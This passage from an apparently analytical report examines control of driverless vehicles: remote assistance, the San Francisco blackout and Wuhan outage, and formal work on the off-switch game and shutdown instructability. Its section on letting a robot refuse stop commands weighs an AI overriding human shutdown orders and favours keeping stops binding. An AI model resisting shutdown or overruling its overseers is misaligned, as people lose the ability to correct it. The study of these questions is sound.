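Waymo reserves such decisions for its specialist Event Response Team, which in February 2026 was the only group that could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds between a car and a US operations centre, which is negligible compared with a 30-second wait. Finding a trained person who is free may take longer. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty for some 3,000 robotaxis. The response team was only part of that group.

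The car also needs to keep making its own checks after a person approves the movement. Operators told US Senator Edward Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff, but his office cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo incident that casts doubt on this claim.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had a problem closer to Cruise's. On 8 May 2025, a person on an electric scooter hit a stopped Zoox car in San Francisco and fell beside it. The car began to move, then stopped without touching the rider again. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), which covers 270 vehicles, explains that below 0.5 metres per second the software could lose track of somebody lying beside the car. A software update was meant to improve this tracking and keep the car still when somebody is close, according to Carrier Management (2025).

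Zoox also has a separate system that detects impacts and alerts remote staff. Such an alert is much more useful if the car stays still until somebody has looked. Otherwise, the car may drive off while staff are still opening the video, as Cruise's car did.

Staying still can also prolong an injury. In Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025, a Waymo stopped on the foot of a teenage passenger who was getting out. It stayed there until emergency crews lifted one side of the car, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. Waymo said the passenger had opened the door while the car was still moving. Rolling off his foot might have freed him sooner, but only someone who could see how he was trapped could judge whether that was safe.

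Police may also give the car instructions after a crash. In April 2026 the UK proposed UN guidance on how automated vehicles should respond to such instructions. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) lists "stop after collision" and "move out of way" among the examples. An officer who tells a car to clear the lane may not know that somebody is underneath, so the car should still check before moving.

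## Dividing authority between the robot and people

After a collision, a police officer may tell a driverless car to clear the lane while a remote assistant tells it to stay put. Designers need to decide in advance whose instruction the car follows. The answer can differ for stopping a robot, holding it still and letting it move again, because each decision requires different knowledge.

### Who can stop, hold or restart a robot

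| Who | What they can see | How fast they can act | How they can err | Suitable authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's software | Whatever its sensors cover, in all directions at once | Fractions of a second | Misses something and has no sign of the mistake | Stop at any time; restart after a routine stop |
| Remote assistant | Camera images and the robot's proposed plan | Seconds, or longer when many robots ask at once | Misreads the scene or answers from old images | Stop and hold; approve a restart |
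| Remote driver | Camera images, slightly delayed | About a second per correction, once connected | Brakes or steers too late, or loses the link | Move a stopped robot slowly to a better place |
| Passenger | The cabin, and the street through the windows | Seconds, if awake and able | Panics, misjudges the traffic or sleeps through the problem | Request a stop; keep the vehicle still while getting out |
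| Police officer or firefighter | The whole scene, including hazards the robot cannot recognise | Seconds once beside the robot, but minutes to get there | Does not know how the robot will respond | Stop and hold; order a move |
| Operating company | Data from the whole fleet, but little about any one street | Minutes to days | Halts safe robots or leaves faulty ones running | Withdraw robots and return them to service |

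Anyone who notices a danger should be able to request a stop, since one person may have seen something that everyone else missed. A restart is safe only if no danger remains, and it is harder to confirm this than to notice a single danger. Fewer people should therefore be able to order a restart, and the robot's own checks should still apply even when they do.

None of these people is always available. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man who fell asleep while riding home from a party late at night. The next thing he remembers is Los Angeles firefighters opening the door to ask if he was OK. A sleeping passenger can't report a fault or press a button.

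### Remote assistance and remote driving

In February and March 2026, seven US operators described their remote staff in letters to Senator Edward Markey. Aurora (2026) wrote that its staff can only advise its driverless trucks, and that a truck follows a suggestion only if it can do so safely. If nobody answers, the truck is meant to pull off the freeway by itself. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox also rule out remote driving.

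Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. A remote operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped on a high-speed road, a specialist can prompt it to roll onto the shoulder at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

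Delay matters much more for remote driving, because the person has to react to what is happening on the road. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, compares the delays that companies reported. May Mobility's one-way delay was usually 100 to 140 milliseconds but could reach 500. Nuro's was 200 milliseconds. Motional's was 300 milliseconds from the car to the assistant and 80 in the other direction.

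The senator's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and found no established limit for remote assistance. It treats the variation in delay between companies as evidence of serious risk. That seems too strong for companies whose remote staff only give advice, since an assistant spends seconds studying the scene anyway. Tesla, which allows remote driving, gave no delay figures.

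If a remote driver had Motional's delays and took one second to react, a car travelling at 10 mph (16 km/h) would cover about 6 metres before the brakes responded and another 3 metres while stopping. At 110 km/h, it would travel 42 metres before it began to slow. A low speed limit therefore makes remote driving workable for clearing a lane, though a car moving at 10 mph on a motorway would obstruct other traffic.

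The two methods also fail differently when the data link breaks. A car that was only receiving advice can continue with its own fallback, and Waymo's cars are designed to keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. A remotely driven car has to take over partway through a manoeuvre that a person started, possibly in a situation its own software could not handle. Tesla checks the connection and the car's condition before it accepts commands, and the car must be stationary when direct control begins. These checks reduce the risk, but the connection can still fail later, while the car is crossing a lane.

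Companies say that the software remains responsible for the driving during remote assistance, but it does not always reject bad advice. In the NTSB case that the senator's office cites, a Waymo relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. The software often requests help because it cannot interpret the scene, so it may also be unable to recognise a wrong answer.

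Remote driving makes it clearer who controlled the car, but the remote driver may not deserve all the blame for a crash, because the company chooses the cameras, the data link and the number of staff. Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely* relays Wired's warning that remote drivers may lack a complete picture of the scene.

Outsiders can't calculate how often remote staff make mistakes, because all seven companies refused to say how often staff intervene. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before anyone answers. Motional says the share of its remote interactions involving unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% in 2022 to about 6%. That is encouraging for this type of problem, but it doesn't show whether the total number of interactions fell.

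### How much to leave to people

The best argument for leaving decisions to the robot is that many dangers develop faster than a person can respond to its request for help. Data links also tend to fail in the disasters where help is most needed. When a power cut disabled traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, a surge of requests from Waymo's cars delayed the replies, according to a Reuters report republished by Insurance Journal. A robot that can reach a safe place on its own does not have to wait in traffic for a reply.

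People are most useful for catching errors that the robot cannot detect itself. The Cruise car's software had lost track of the woman underneath it, so nothing prompted it to check whether she was there. A person watching the recording had a separate source of information. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, told Reuters that the whole point of remote staff is to be there when the system does not respond as it should. She wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and require backup staff for major failures.

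A person who approves every movement does not necessarily have much control. "Meaningful human control", a term from the debate over autonomous weapons, is the demand that people have more than a nominal role. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it. The system must respond to the reasons that the relevant people consider important, and its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who understands the system and their own moral responsibility for it.

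An assistant who approves a path after three seconds, using a camera that does not show the space under the car, may satisfy neither condition. A car that brakes by itself could satisfy both if its designers can defend the braking rule and somebody at the company answers for it. Meaningful control therefore requires that anyone who authorises a restart have the time and information to refuse, but not that a person approve each stop.

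### The off-switch game with a costly stop

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model to study when a robot has reason to let a person switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but does not know exactly how good its planned action would be. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the person, and switching the robot off is worth zero.

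A rational person allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative. Asking the person is therefore never worse than always acting or always switching off, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be positive or negative.

For a robot on a motorway, a stop may cause a loss of c instead of having no effect. The person should then allow the action whenever U is greater than −c. With E standing for the average over everything the robot considers possible, the result becomes

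value of asking = E[max(U, −c)] ≥ max(E[U], −c)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the value of stopping to zero for convenience. Their proof still holds when stopping causes harm, because it depends only on the difference in value between acting and stopping. However harmful the stop is, asking a person who answers instantly and makes no mistakes never leads to a worse outcome.

For example, suppose continuing is worth 10 if the road is clear and −100 if there is danger, and the chance of danger is 5%.

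| Choice | Value if a stop costs nothing | Value if a stop costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Continue without asking | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Stop without asking | 0 | −20 |
| Ask an instant, unerring person | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| Ask an instant person who is wrong one time in five | 6.6 | 2.0 |

If a stop carries no penalty, the robot does better by asking a person, even one who is wrong one time in five. With a penalty of 20, it does better by continuing without asking that person, because a mistaken stop on a clear road turns a gain of 10 into a loss of 20, and clear roads are far more common than dangerous ones. The penalty lowers the highest error rate at which asking is worthwhile from about 34% to about 12%.

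Delay can also make asking a person not worthwhile. If each second of waiting adds 0.1 to the expected loss, asking someone who is never wrong is worthwhile only if they answer within 40 seconds. For someone who is wrong one time in 20, the limit is about 24 seconds.

In the original game, the robot can wait without causing harm. But a car that stops in a traffic lane to wait for an answer can cause the harm that asking was meant to prevent. The car should ask early, while it can still drive safely, or wait somewhere off the road. Waymo's cars keep driving where they can while a request is open, which fits this advice.

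Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also modelled human error, assuming that people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. That may be too generous to remote staff, who can make serious mistakes when the camera view is misleading, as in the Cruise crash. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) criticises an earlier version of the game for treating an irrational person as someone who tries to get the worst outcome. That assumption is too harsh for a remote assistant who makes an honest mistake because of a poor view.

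The example also shows a risk in teaching robots that stops can be harmful. Asking a person who never errs improves on the next best choice by 5 when a stop does no harm, but by only 4 when the harm is 20. If the robot rates the harm of a stop at 100, the benefit disappears, because stopping would be as bad as the danger. A robot that overestimates the harm of stopping therefore gains little, by its own estimate, from accepting a stop command. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) similarly finds that a robot has less incentive to let a person switch it off if it is too certain of what they want and knows they are irrational.

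*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) instead treats shutdown as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the robot's task. This would keep the robot from weighing its unfinished work against the command. But the approach suits vehicles poorly, because the task determines whether a vehicle is in a car park or on a level crossing when the command arrives.

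### Human control when shutdown does harm

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a standard that deals directly with harmful shutdowns. They call a system "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: if a person tells the system to shut down, it always does.
- Vigilance: the system ensures that the person requests a shutdown whenever continuing would be worse, given what the person can observe.
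- Caution: shutting the system down would not, on average, leave people below a neutral level of welfare.

Together, these conditions guarantee that the system does people no harm on average. Carey and Everitt added the caution condition because a system might obey every command but make shutting it down so disastrous that nobody dares to give the order. A car in the middle lane of a motorway can put its passengers in that position without anyone intending it.

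People could still have a kind of control over a system that is not cautious. Carey and Everitt prove that an obedient system that keeps people vigilant does at least as well as shutting down would. This holds even if people change their minds about what they want, provided the change does not make them less vigilant. But a system can do as well as shutting down and still cause harm. If stopping a car would cause 20 units of harm and driving on would cause 19, people can choose freely between the two, but both options are bad.

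A designer can meet the caution condition in two ways. One is to keep the robot out of situations where stopping is harmful, which is the aim of planning methods that always keep a safe fallback available. The other is to define shutdown as something other than cutting the power. Carey and Everitt give the example of a system that controls an electricity network, where switching the system off directly could be dangerous. Ideally, they write, a system that shuts down would stop influencing the world and return control responsibly. For a car, that could mean driving to a refuge and then switching off.

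Caution is an average, however, which makes the test too lenient for a vehicle. If 99 stops each leave people 1 unit better off and the hundredth leaves them 50 units worse off, the average is still positive. A designer should apply the test separately to each kind of place and traffic, so that many harmless stops in car parks can't offset a deadly one on a bridge.

The standard is also hard to implement. The system would have to know what people value to measure vigilance and caution exactly, and with that knowledge it would have little need for instructions. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as having the system explain its plans and prefer actions with small or reversible effects. A delivery robot could do both by choosing to wait on a traffic island and telling a remote assistant about that plan.

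### Letting a robot refuse

If a stop can be harmful, one option is to let the robot refuse it. Carey and Everitt call a system "shutdown aligned" if it shuts down whenever it needs to, whether or not anyone tells it to. Such a system can benefit people while ignoring their instructions, but only as long as it judges correctly what they need. It may also keep overruling people who simply want it to obey.

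Suppose people give a robot 1,000 stop commands. In 800 cases the danger is real, and continuing would cause 100 units of harm each time. In the other 200, continuing would cause no harm. An immediate halt always causes 20 units, so a robot that always obeys causes 20,000 units in total.

If the robot may refuse and its software misjudges one case in ten, it correctly refuses 180 unnecessary stops but also drives on into 80 real dangers. The total harm rises to 22,800. Refusing reduces harm only if the software is wrong in fewer than about 6% of cases. People often order a stop when the software has missed something, so its error rate when told to stop could be far higher than in ordinary driving.

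The robot can instead treat the command to stop as binding but choose how to carry it out. In the same example, it would replace each refusal with a slower stop in a safer place. Suppose such a stop causes 5 units of harm when there is no danger. Total harm would then be lower than with immediate halts if the slower stop caused no more than about 54 units in each of the 80 cases the software misjudged, compared with 100 for outright refusal.

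| Design | What the person decides | What the software decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate halt | That the robot stops here and now | Nothing | The person has to judge the effects of stopping |
| Stop in the safest way | That the robot stops | Where and how, within a time limit | Software that has missed the danger may stop too slowly |
| Separate commands for halting and pulling over | Which kind of stop to make | How to carry it out | A frightened person may choose the wrong one |
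| Right to refuse | Nothing final | Whether to stop at all | The robot may drive on into a danger that only the person has noticed |

The best design for a car probably combines the second and third. One press of a button would make the car slow down at once and stop in the safest place it can reach within a time limit, perhaps 15 seconds in a city and a minute on a motorway. The limit keeps the car from searching indefinitely for a perfect place to stop, and the delay protects a passenger who has not thought about the traffic. A second press would make the car halt immediately, so that someone who has seen a child in front of it can overrule the software.

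Some machines need a different second command. For a drone in the air, it should mean landing immediately, not cutting the motors.

### How drivers respond to an automatic stop

In a car that still has a steering wheel, the person may interrupt the fallback. Cortez, Large and Burnett warned in *What Just Happened?* (2021) that a driver who is busy with something else may not expect an automatic stop and may react unpredictably. In *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles* (2024), Karakaya ran four experiments on how people respond.

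In the first, 49 people watched videos of a car handling situations on a three-lane motorway. They preferred changing lanes to stopping. When the car was in the right-hand lane, only about 12% chose stopping in that lane, and about 37% chose stopping on the shoulder.

Karakaya then put 56 people in a moving driving simulator. The car met an obstacle and began an automatic stop, once in its own lane and once on the shoulder. It could have finished both stops by itself, but about 64% of participants intervened in at least one. Most steered left to overtake the obstacle. They did not reliably notice traffic coming from behind, and four crashed.

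For some participants, Karakaya disabled the pedals and made the steering wheel very hard to turn. This did not significantly change how many people intervened. Some overcame the resistance and steered anyway, and the group with the disabled pedals had more dangerous events in total. Karakaya concluded that blocking would have to include the steering too. That would prevent these crashes, but it would also stop a driver from correcting a real mistake by the software.

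Better information helped somewhat. In a third study, 36 people used a head-up display that showed the car's planned path and the obstacle. One version also recommended what the driver should do. About 73% of participants still intervened at least once, whichever version they had. But when there was traffic in the middle lane, 70% moved left anyway with the basic display, compared with 21% with the recommendations.

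In the fourth study, 35 participants drove near automated cars that stopped on the shoulder, swerved left or stopped in the lane. The shoulder stop was the easiest for these other drivers to handle, the lane stop was the hardest, and the swerve, which imitated a driver's intervention, was in between. People therefore have good reason to dislike a stop in the lane, even though their own response to it may be dangerous.

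These studies all used simulators or video, and the drivers could see an obstacle that seemed easy to overtake. They might have behaved differently if the car had stopped because of a brake fault they couldn't see. The results also provide little evidence about passengers in a robotaxi, because they usually have nothing to steer with.

The timing of interventions is still useful for cars with a steering wheel. Participants first intervened after about six seconds in the second study and four in the third, so the car has only a few seconds to inform the driver. Unlike "System fault", a message such as "Stopping on the shoulder, traffic on your left" gives the driver both the plan and the reason not to swerve.

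### Controls for passengers and responders

California requires operators of driverless passenger services to have a safety plan. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) lists what the plan must cover, including how passengers can reach the company and how the company will respond to hostile people inside or outside the car. The measures must also work for passengers with disabilities. Waymo's updated plan includes a prompt on the car's screen for passengers who need urgent support and a tool that lets staff arrange another ride after an interrupted trip.

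A replacement ride helps once the passenger is at the roadside, but not while the car is in the middle lane of a motorway. A screen is a poor emergency control for someone who is blind or panicking, or whose car has lost power. The most important controls should therefore be physical buttons or handles that people can find by touch.

| Control | Who uses it | What it does | Protection against mistakes and misuse |
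|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Passenger | One press for the safest stop within a time limit, two for an immediate halt | A cover or firm button prevents accidental presses |
| Threat | Passenger | Locks the doors, connects staff and lets the car leave by any clear path | The car still does not drive at people |
| Help | Passenger | Opens a voice line to staff | A second network, and a direct call to emergency services if staff do not answer |
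| Door release | Passenger | Opens the door by hand once the car is stationary, even without power | A warning about traffic on that side |
| Hold | Responder outside | Keeps a stationary car still until a responder releases it or staff confirm that the responder has finished | A light shows that the hold is active |
| Move aside | Responder outside | Lets a responder direct the car, drive it slowly or release its wheels and push it | Staff verify the responder, with a key or code as backup |

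The threat button is for situations where an attacker stands in front of a car to keep it from moving. If the way is clear, the car might reverse or go round the attacker. If not, it should stay locked while staff call the police, unless the passenger chooses to get out.

An attacker could also misuse an outside control, but a hold button adds little risk because an attacker can already keep the car from moving by standing in front of it. A control that opens the doors from outside is much riskier, so it should require verification, except after a serious crash or fire, when the car should unlock itself.

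An officer or firefighter's order to stay stopped should override a restart approved by remote staff, because the person at the scene can see more. When a responder orders the car to move, it should do so only if its own checks pass, and it should tell the responder if it finds someone in the way. If its sensors have failed, the responder needs a way to move it by hand after checking that the path is clear. These controls have to work for a firefighter who has never seen that model before, whatever the law requires of operators.

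Remote staff also need to know who is in the car. Motional's remote assistants have only the outside cameras and sensors, so they can't see or hear inside the cabin. This protects passengers' privacy, but the assistants can't tell whether a passenger is unconscious or climbing out. A separate support worker could speak to the passenger and report back to the assistant before the car moves. Tesla's remote staff can talk to passengers and lock or unlock the doors.

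If a passenger does not answer, staff should not assume that the passenger is safe or agrees to wait. The car could sound a chime and then play a louder message while it continues to a refuge. If the passenger still does not respond, staff could look through a cabin camera for signs of sleep or illness before calling an ambulance. This check might avoid some emergency calls about people who are only asleep.

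Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that it would be irresponsible to show a big red off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. A button that makes the car pull over would be much less dangerous for a toddler to press than one that halts it in traffic. On such a trip, the second press could call a member of staff instead of stopping the car at once.

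## Preparing for many robots stopping at once

A driverless car that stops in a city street for five minutes is usually a nuisance. Other drivers go round it until a remote assistant or a recovery crew deals with it. If a hundred cars stop in the same part of town within half an hour, drivers have fewer ways round, and the same few assistants and crews have to help every car.

Cars in a fleet share software, maps, a data link, a power grid and the weather, so a problem with any of these can stop many of them at once. This would almost never happen if cars failed independently. Suppose 1,000 cars drive around the clock and each gets stuck once in 1,000 hours, so that on average one gets stuck every hour. If the failures were independent, ten or more cars would get stuck in the same hour about once in a thousand years. A shared problem can stop a hundred in one evening. That would add only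 about 1% to the year's 8,760 stops, so an assessor who looked at the annual average would hardly notice it.

A shared cause also undermines the earlier comparison between stopping in a lane and driving on, which treated the wait for help and the harm per minute from blocking the road as fixed. Both rise when many cars stop together. For example, an ambulance may have three possible routes to a patient. If each has a 5% chance of being blocked and the blockages are unrelated, all three are blocked one time in 8,000. If a power cut raises the chance on each route to 50%, all three are blocked one time in eight.

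### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes the software requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go, and the car waits for the answer. These times come from Waymo's account of the day to California's regulator (Waymo, 2026).

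| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | Some signals are already dark, and the cars cross them without notable problems |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above normal, and replies slow down |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends the service and speeds up efforts to park or recall the cars |
| Next day | The service resumes, except where the power is still off |

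The driving software mostly worked. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo had introduced the confirmation check as a precaution during its early deployment and had relied on it in smaller outages, but by December the fleet had grown too large for it.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the state's definition of a stoppage event. In over 96% of these, the car later drove on by itself. Staff or emergency crews had to retrieve the rest. That fits the city's count of at least 63 retrievals, though Waymo's figure includes cars that had parked out of the way.

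According to the city's account, which its county transportation authority (SFCTA) published after a hearing in March 2026, at least three Waymo cars obstructed emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo told the regulator that it could not speculate about responders' experience but knew of two cases in which responders had moved a car by hand.

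City staff also had trouble reaching Waymo, and in one case they waited almost an hour for a response. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of Fast Company's investigation of city records, reports that dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the line, on a day when 911 calls rose by 40%. Six Waymos blocked an intersection at Fisherman's Wharf, and seven blocked a road at Alamo Square.

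Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had called Waymo's co-chief executive and asked her to "get the cars off the road immediately". It is unclear whether Waymo would have suspended the service as early without the call. A city shouldn't have to depend on its mayor being able to call an executive directly.

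Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of the city's emergency department, said at the hearing that responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for the cars (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). Waymo's representatives agreed that the company relied on responders too much.

### What a stoppage event counts

Many accounts of the blackout give the number of stops as the number of stopped cars. SFCTA wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, and Local News Matters wrote that the blackout had made over 1,500 inoperable. Both figures probably come from the count of 1,593 stops. Only 829 Waymo cars entered the area, so at most 829 can have stopped there. The real number may be much lower, because one car could stop at several dark junctions.

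The 96% figure counts a car that drives on after two minutes the same as one that drives on after 40, so it doesn't show that the stops were mostly harmless. Even if every stop had lasted only two minutes, the cars would have stood still for a combined 53 hours.

The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) defines a stoppage event as a stop that lasts a minimum time and in which the car cannot proceed without outside assistance. A reply from a remote assistant counts as outside assistance. Companies must report details of each stoppage event of two minutes or more, plus fleet-wide totals and averages for those of 30 seconds or more. Waiting at a red light or giving way does not count, but if a routine stop turns into a stoppage event, its duration is measured from when the car first stopped.

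The commission's staff originally wanted a report every time a car reached a minimal risk condition. Cruise, Waymo and Zoox wanted to report only the stops that ended in a manual retrieval. Under the companies' version, the data would have shown the blackout as about 63 events and left out the backlog of requests.

Waymo objects that the measure counts too many stops, because without an expert review of each one, nobody can be certain that the car needed the help it received. The 1,593 stops may include cars waiting in ordinary congestion or behind another stationary vehicle, so Waymo says the total does not indicate how its cars affected traffic.

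This is a fair objection to using the total as a count of blocked roads, since a car at the back of a queue adds little to the obstruction. But a Waymo that blocks an ambulance while waiting for help delays the crew whether or not the car needed that help.

Better data could settle much of the argument. For each stop of two minutes or more, the commission collects the duration, the exact location, and whether the car blocked a traffic lane, a crosswalk, a transit vehicle or an emergency crew. Waymo has had much of this data kept confidential, including how long stoppages last. *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* (Hatlestad, 2026), an opinion piece for a climate group, complains about this. Waymo at first withheld even the December total as a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. The company released the total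 three weeks later but declined at the March hearing to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

In 2024 Waymo warned that the public might misread data on routine stops, and the commission called the concern premature. Waymo was right that people would misread the data, but the remedy is to publish how many different cars were involved and how long each one blocked a lane. Those figures would also show how much of the total was ordinary congestion.

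### The Wuhan outage

The public knows much less about what happened in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Police began receiving reports of stationary Apollo Go cars at about 8:57 pm, according to *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026). The taxi stranded on the elevated ring road was one of at least 100 affected cars, according to a traffic officer quoted by Reuters. Police said everyone got out safely and nobody was hurt, although videos showed rear-end collisions.

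Some passengers found it much easier than others to reach help. One, quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), saw a message on the car's screen to stay belted in because staff would arrive in about five minutes. When nobody had come after ten minutes, the passenger pressed the SOS button, reached an agent within seconds and was able to get out. Another was cut off each time they pressed the button, then needed more than 20 calls to reach customer service, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese technology news report *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

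When a hundred cars break down at once, the message to passengers should give a realistic wait, because someone on an elevated road may be deciding whether to walk through traffic. Promising help in five minutes may be reasonable when only one car has broken down.

The police's finding of a "system failure" was only preliminary. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost communication with Baidu's central system than suffered a fault in their driving software. One car played a recorded message giving a "network issue" as the cause, which supports his inference. That car's passenger said it left the main carriageway only after the SOS system responded. If so, the car could still drive and lacked only an instruction, but accounts of the SOS function conflict.

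Some later articles present the inference as fact. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states, without citing an official source, that the cars lost contact with the cloud and stopped under their "minimal risk strategy". Wuhan's transport bureau promised on 2 April to publish the results of its investigation. In late July, neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). FintecDaily reported in September that Baidu still had not explained the failure or its repairs.

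China stopped issuing new robotaxi permits in April. Existing services elsewhere could continue, but companies could not add to their fleets, start new tests or expand to more cities. Regulators completed an industry-wide safety review in late June, then gradually resumed issuing permits, but only in some cities. One of the first went to the company Momenta for trials in Shenzhen.

By early August, Apollo Go had returned to three outlying districts of Wuhan but avoided the busiest central streets. FintecDaily found that users in one of these districts could place orders but waited a long time without getting a car. Baidu had also updated its terms of service to list network faults and power failures among the risks that passengers accept when they order a ride, but this does not protect a driver who runs into the back of a stationary robotaxi.

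### How a queue of requests grows

The backlog in San Francisco grew quickly because requests arrived faster than staff could clear them. Suppose 30 assistants each clear one request a minute and 45 requests arrive every minute. The queue grows by 15 a minute, so after 20 minutes 300 requests are waiting. Because the assistants clear 30 a minute in total, a request arriving then waits 10 minutes for an answer.

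An operator has little time to notice the surge, because the wait reaches two minutes, long enough for a stoppage event, just four minutes after the surge begins. The delays also outlast the surge. If it ends after 20 minutes and requests return to 15 a minute, the assistants need another 20 minutes to clear the queue, or 100 minutes if the normal load is 27 a minute.

Small changes can have large effects on such a queue, provided they come early.

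| Change | Longest queue in the first 20 minutes | Longest wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 10 minutes |
| Ten more assistants from the start | 100 | 2.5 minutes |
| 40% fewer requests from the start | Almost none | Almost none |
| 40% fewer requests after 10 minutes | 150 | 5 minutes |
| Half the cars parked after 5 minutes | 75 | 2.5 minutes |

Cutting requests by 40% leaves 27 a minute, which 30 assistants can just handle. If the cut comes after 10 minutes, though, the existing queue shrinks by only three requests a minute and takes another 50 minutes to clear.

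Real queues can be worse because waiting cars can cause more requests. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others, and warned that poor handling of requests could make delays keep growing. In the example, if every 50 waiting cars cause one extra request a minute, the queue reaches about 370 cars after 20 minutes.

A limited fleet has the opposite effect, because a waiting car does not send a second request. Suppose the requests come from 900 cars that each ask for help after 20 minutes of driving. Fewer requests arrive as more cars get stuck, and the queue levels off at about 300 stopped cars. An operator might mistake this for a recovery, even though a third of the fleet is still in the way.

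Assistants can also answer the most urgent requests first. If one request in 20 comes from a car that is blocking an emergency crew or other robotaxis, giving those requests priority raises everyone else's wait only from 10 minutes to about 11. But a car may not detect that it is blocking an ambulance two vehicles back, so calls from emergency crews have to go into the same queue. Waymo told the March hearing that it had created a kind of triage system.

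### Letting the cars decide

Cars would depend less on the queue if they could act on their own when no answer came. With a one-minute time limit in the example, at most 45 cars would be waiting at once. Each minute, assistants would answer 30 requests and 15 cars would act on their own. At a dark signal, a car acting on its own could treat the intersection as a four-way stop and cross if the way was clear, or it could turn off the road and park.

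The time limit reduces safety somewhat, because 900 cars would act without confirmation in an hour. If an assistant's check would have prevented one injury in every 100,000 crossings, the limit would add roughly a 1% chance of an injury per hour. That seems much less harmful than having 300 cars stand in junctions during an emergency. However, the injury rate here is invented, and a company would have to estimate its own from past requests by checking how often assistants told a car not to go and whether they were right.

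Some requests should never expire. For example, a car that may have somebody underneath it has to stay still however long the queue is. At junctions where police are directing traffic, as they were during the blackout, a car that applies the four-way-stop rule may drive against an officer's signal. The car should therefore look for a way to turn off before it reaches such a junction. AutoSpies' *Google Recalls Robotaxis Because They Can't Deal With Road Closures* noted that Waymo's November 2026 recall covered problems with manually controlled intersections.

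If communication fails, every car's timer starts at the same time, and a hundred cars could then head for the same few kerb spaces at once. The designer can give each car a different place to park in advance and, on slow streets, vary the time limit at random by up to a minute or so. On a fast road, the car should head for a refuge as soon as it loses the connection instead of waiting in its lane.

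A draft Chinese national standard, completed on 16 June, would require an automated driving system to respond sensibly by itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, according to 凤凰网科技. Smith objects to classing a car that can only stop in its lane as Level 4, and the same objection applies to a car that just pauses there while it waits for help.

Waymo has chosen to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context when they see a dark signal and less reason to send a request. One dark signal could be a camera fault, but when hundreds of cars report them across a district, an outage is much more likely.

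The flag is probably the cheapest remedy, and in the queue example it could be enough if it came early. But it has to reach the cars, and a power cut can also disable mobile networks, so the software should also be able to infer a power cut from several dark traffic signals in a row. A flag for power cuts would not have helped in Wuhan if the cars there had lost their connection.

### Withdrawing cars before they get stuck

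Waymo now has an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. On 20 December, requests did not surge until about 5 pm, five hours after the first signals went dark and two hours after Waymo's own facilities lost power. An alert based on requests would have saved part of the 55 minutes before the suspension. One based on the number of dark signals could have given several hours' notice, but Waymo might then withdraw cars during outages they would have handled well.

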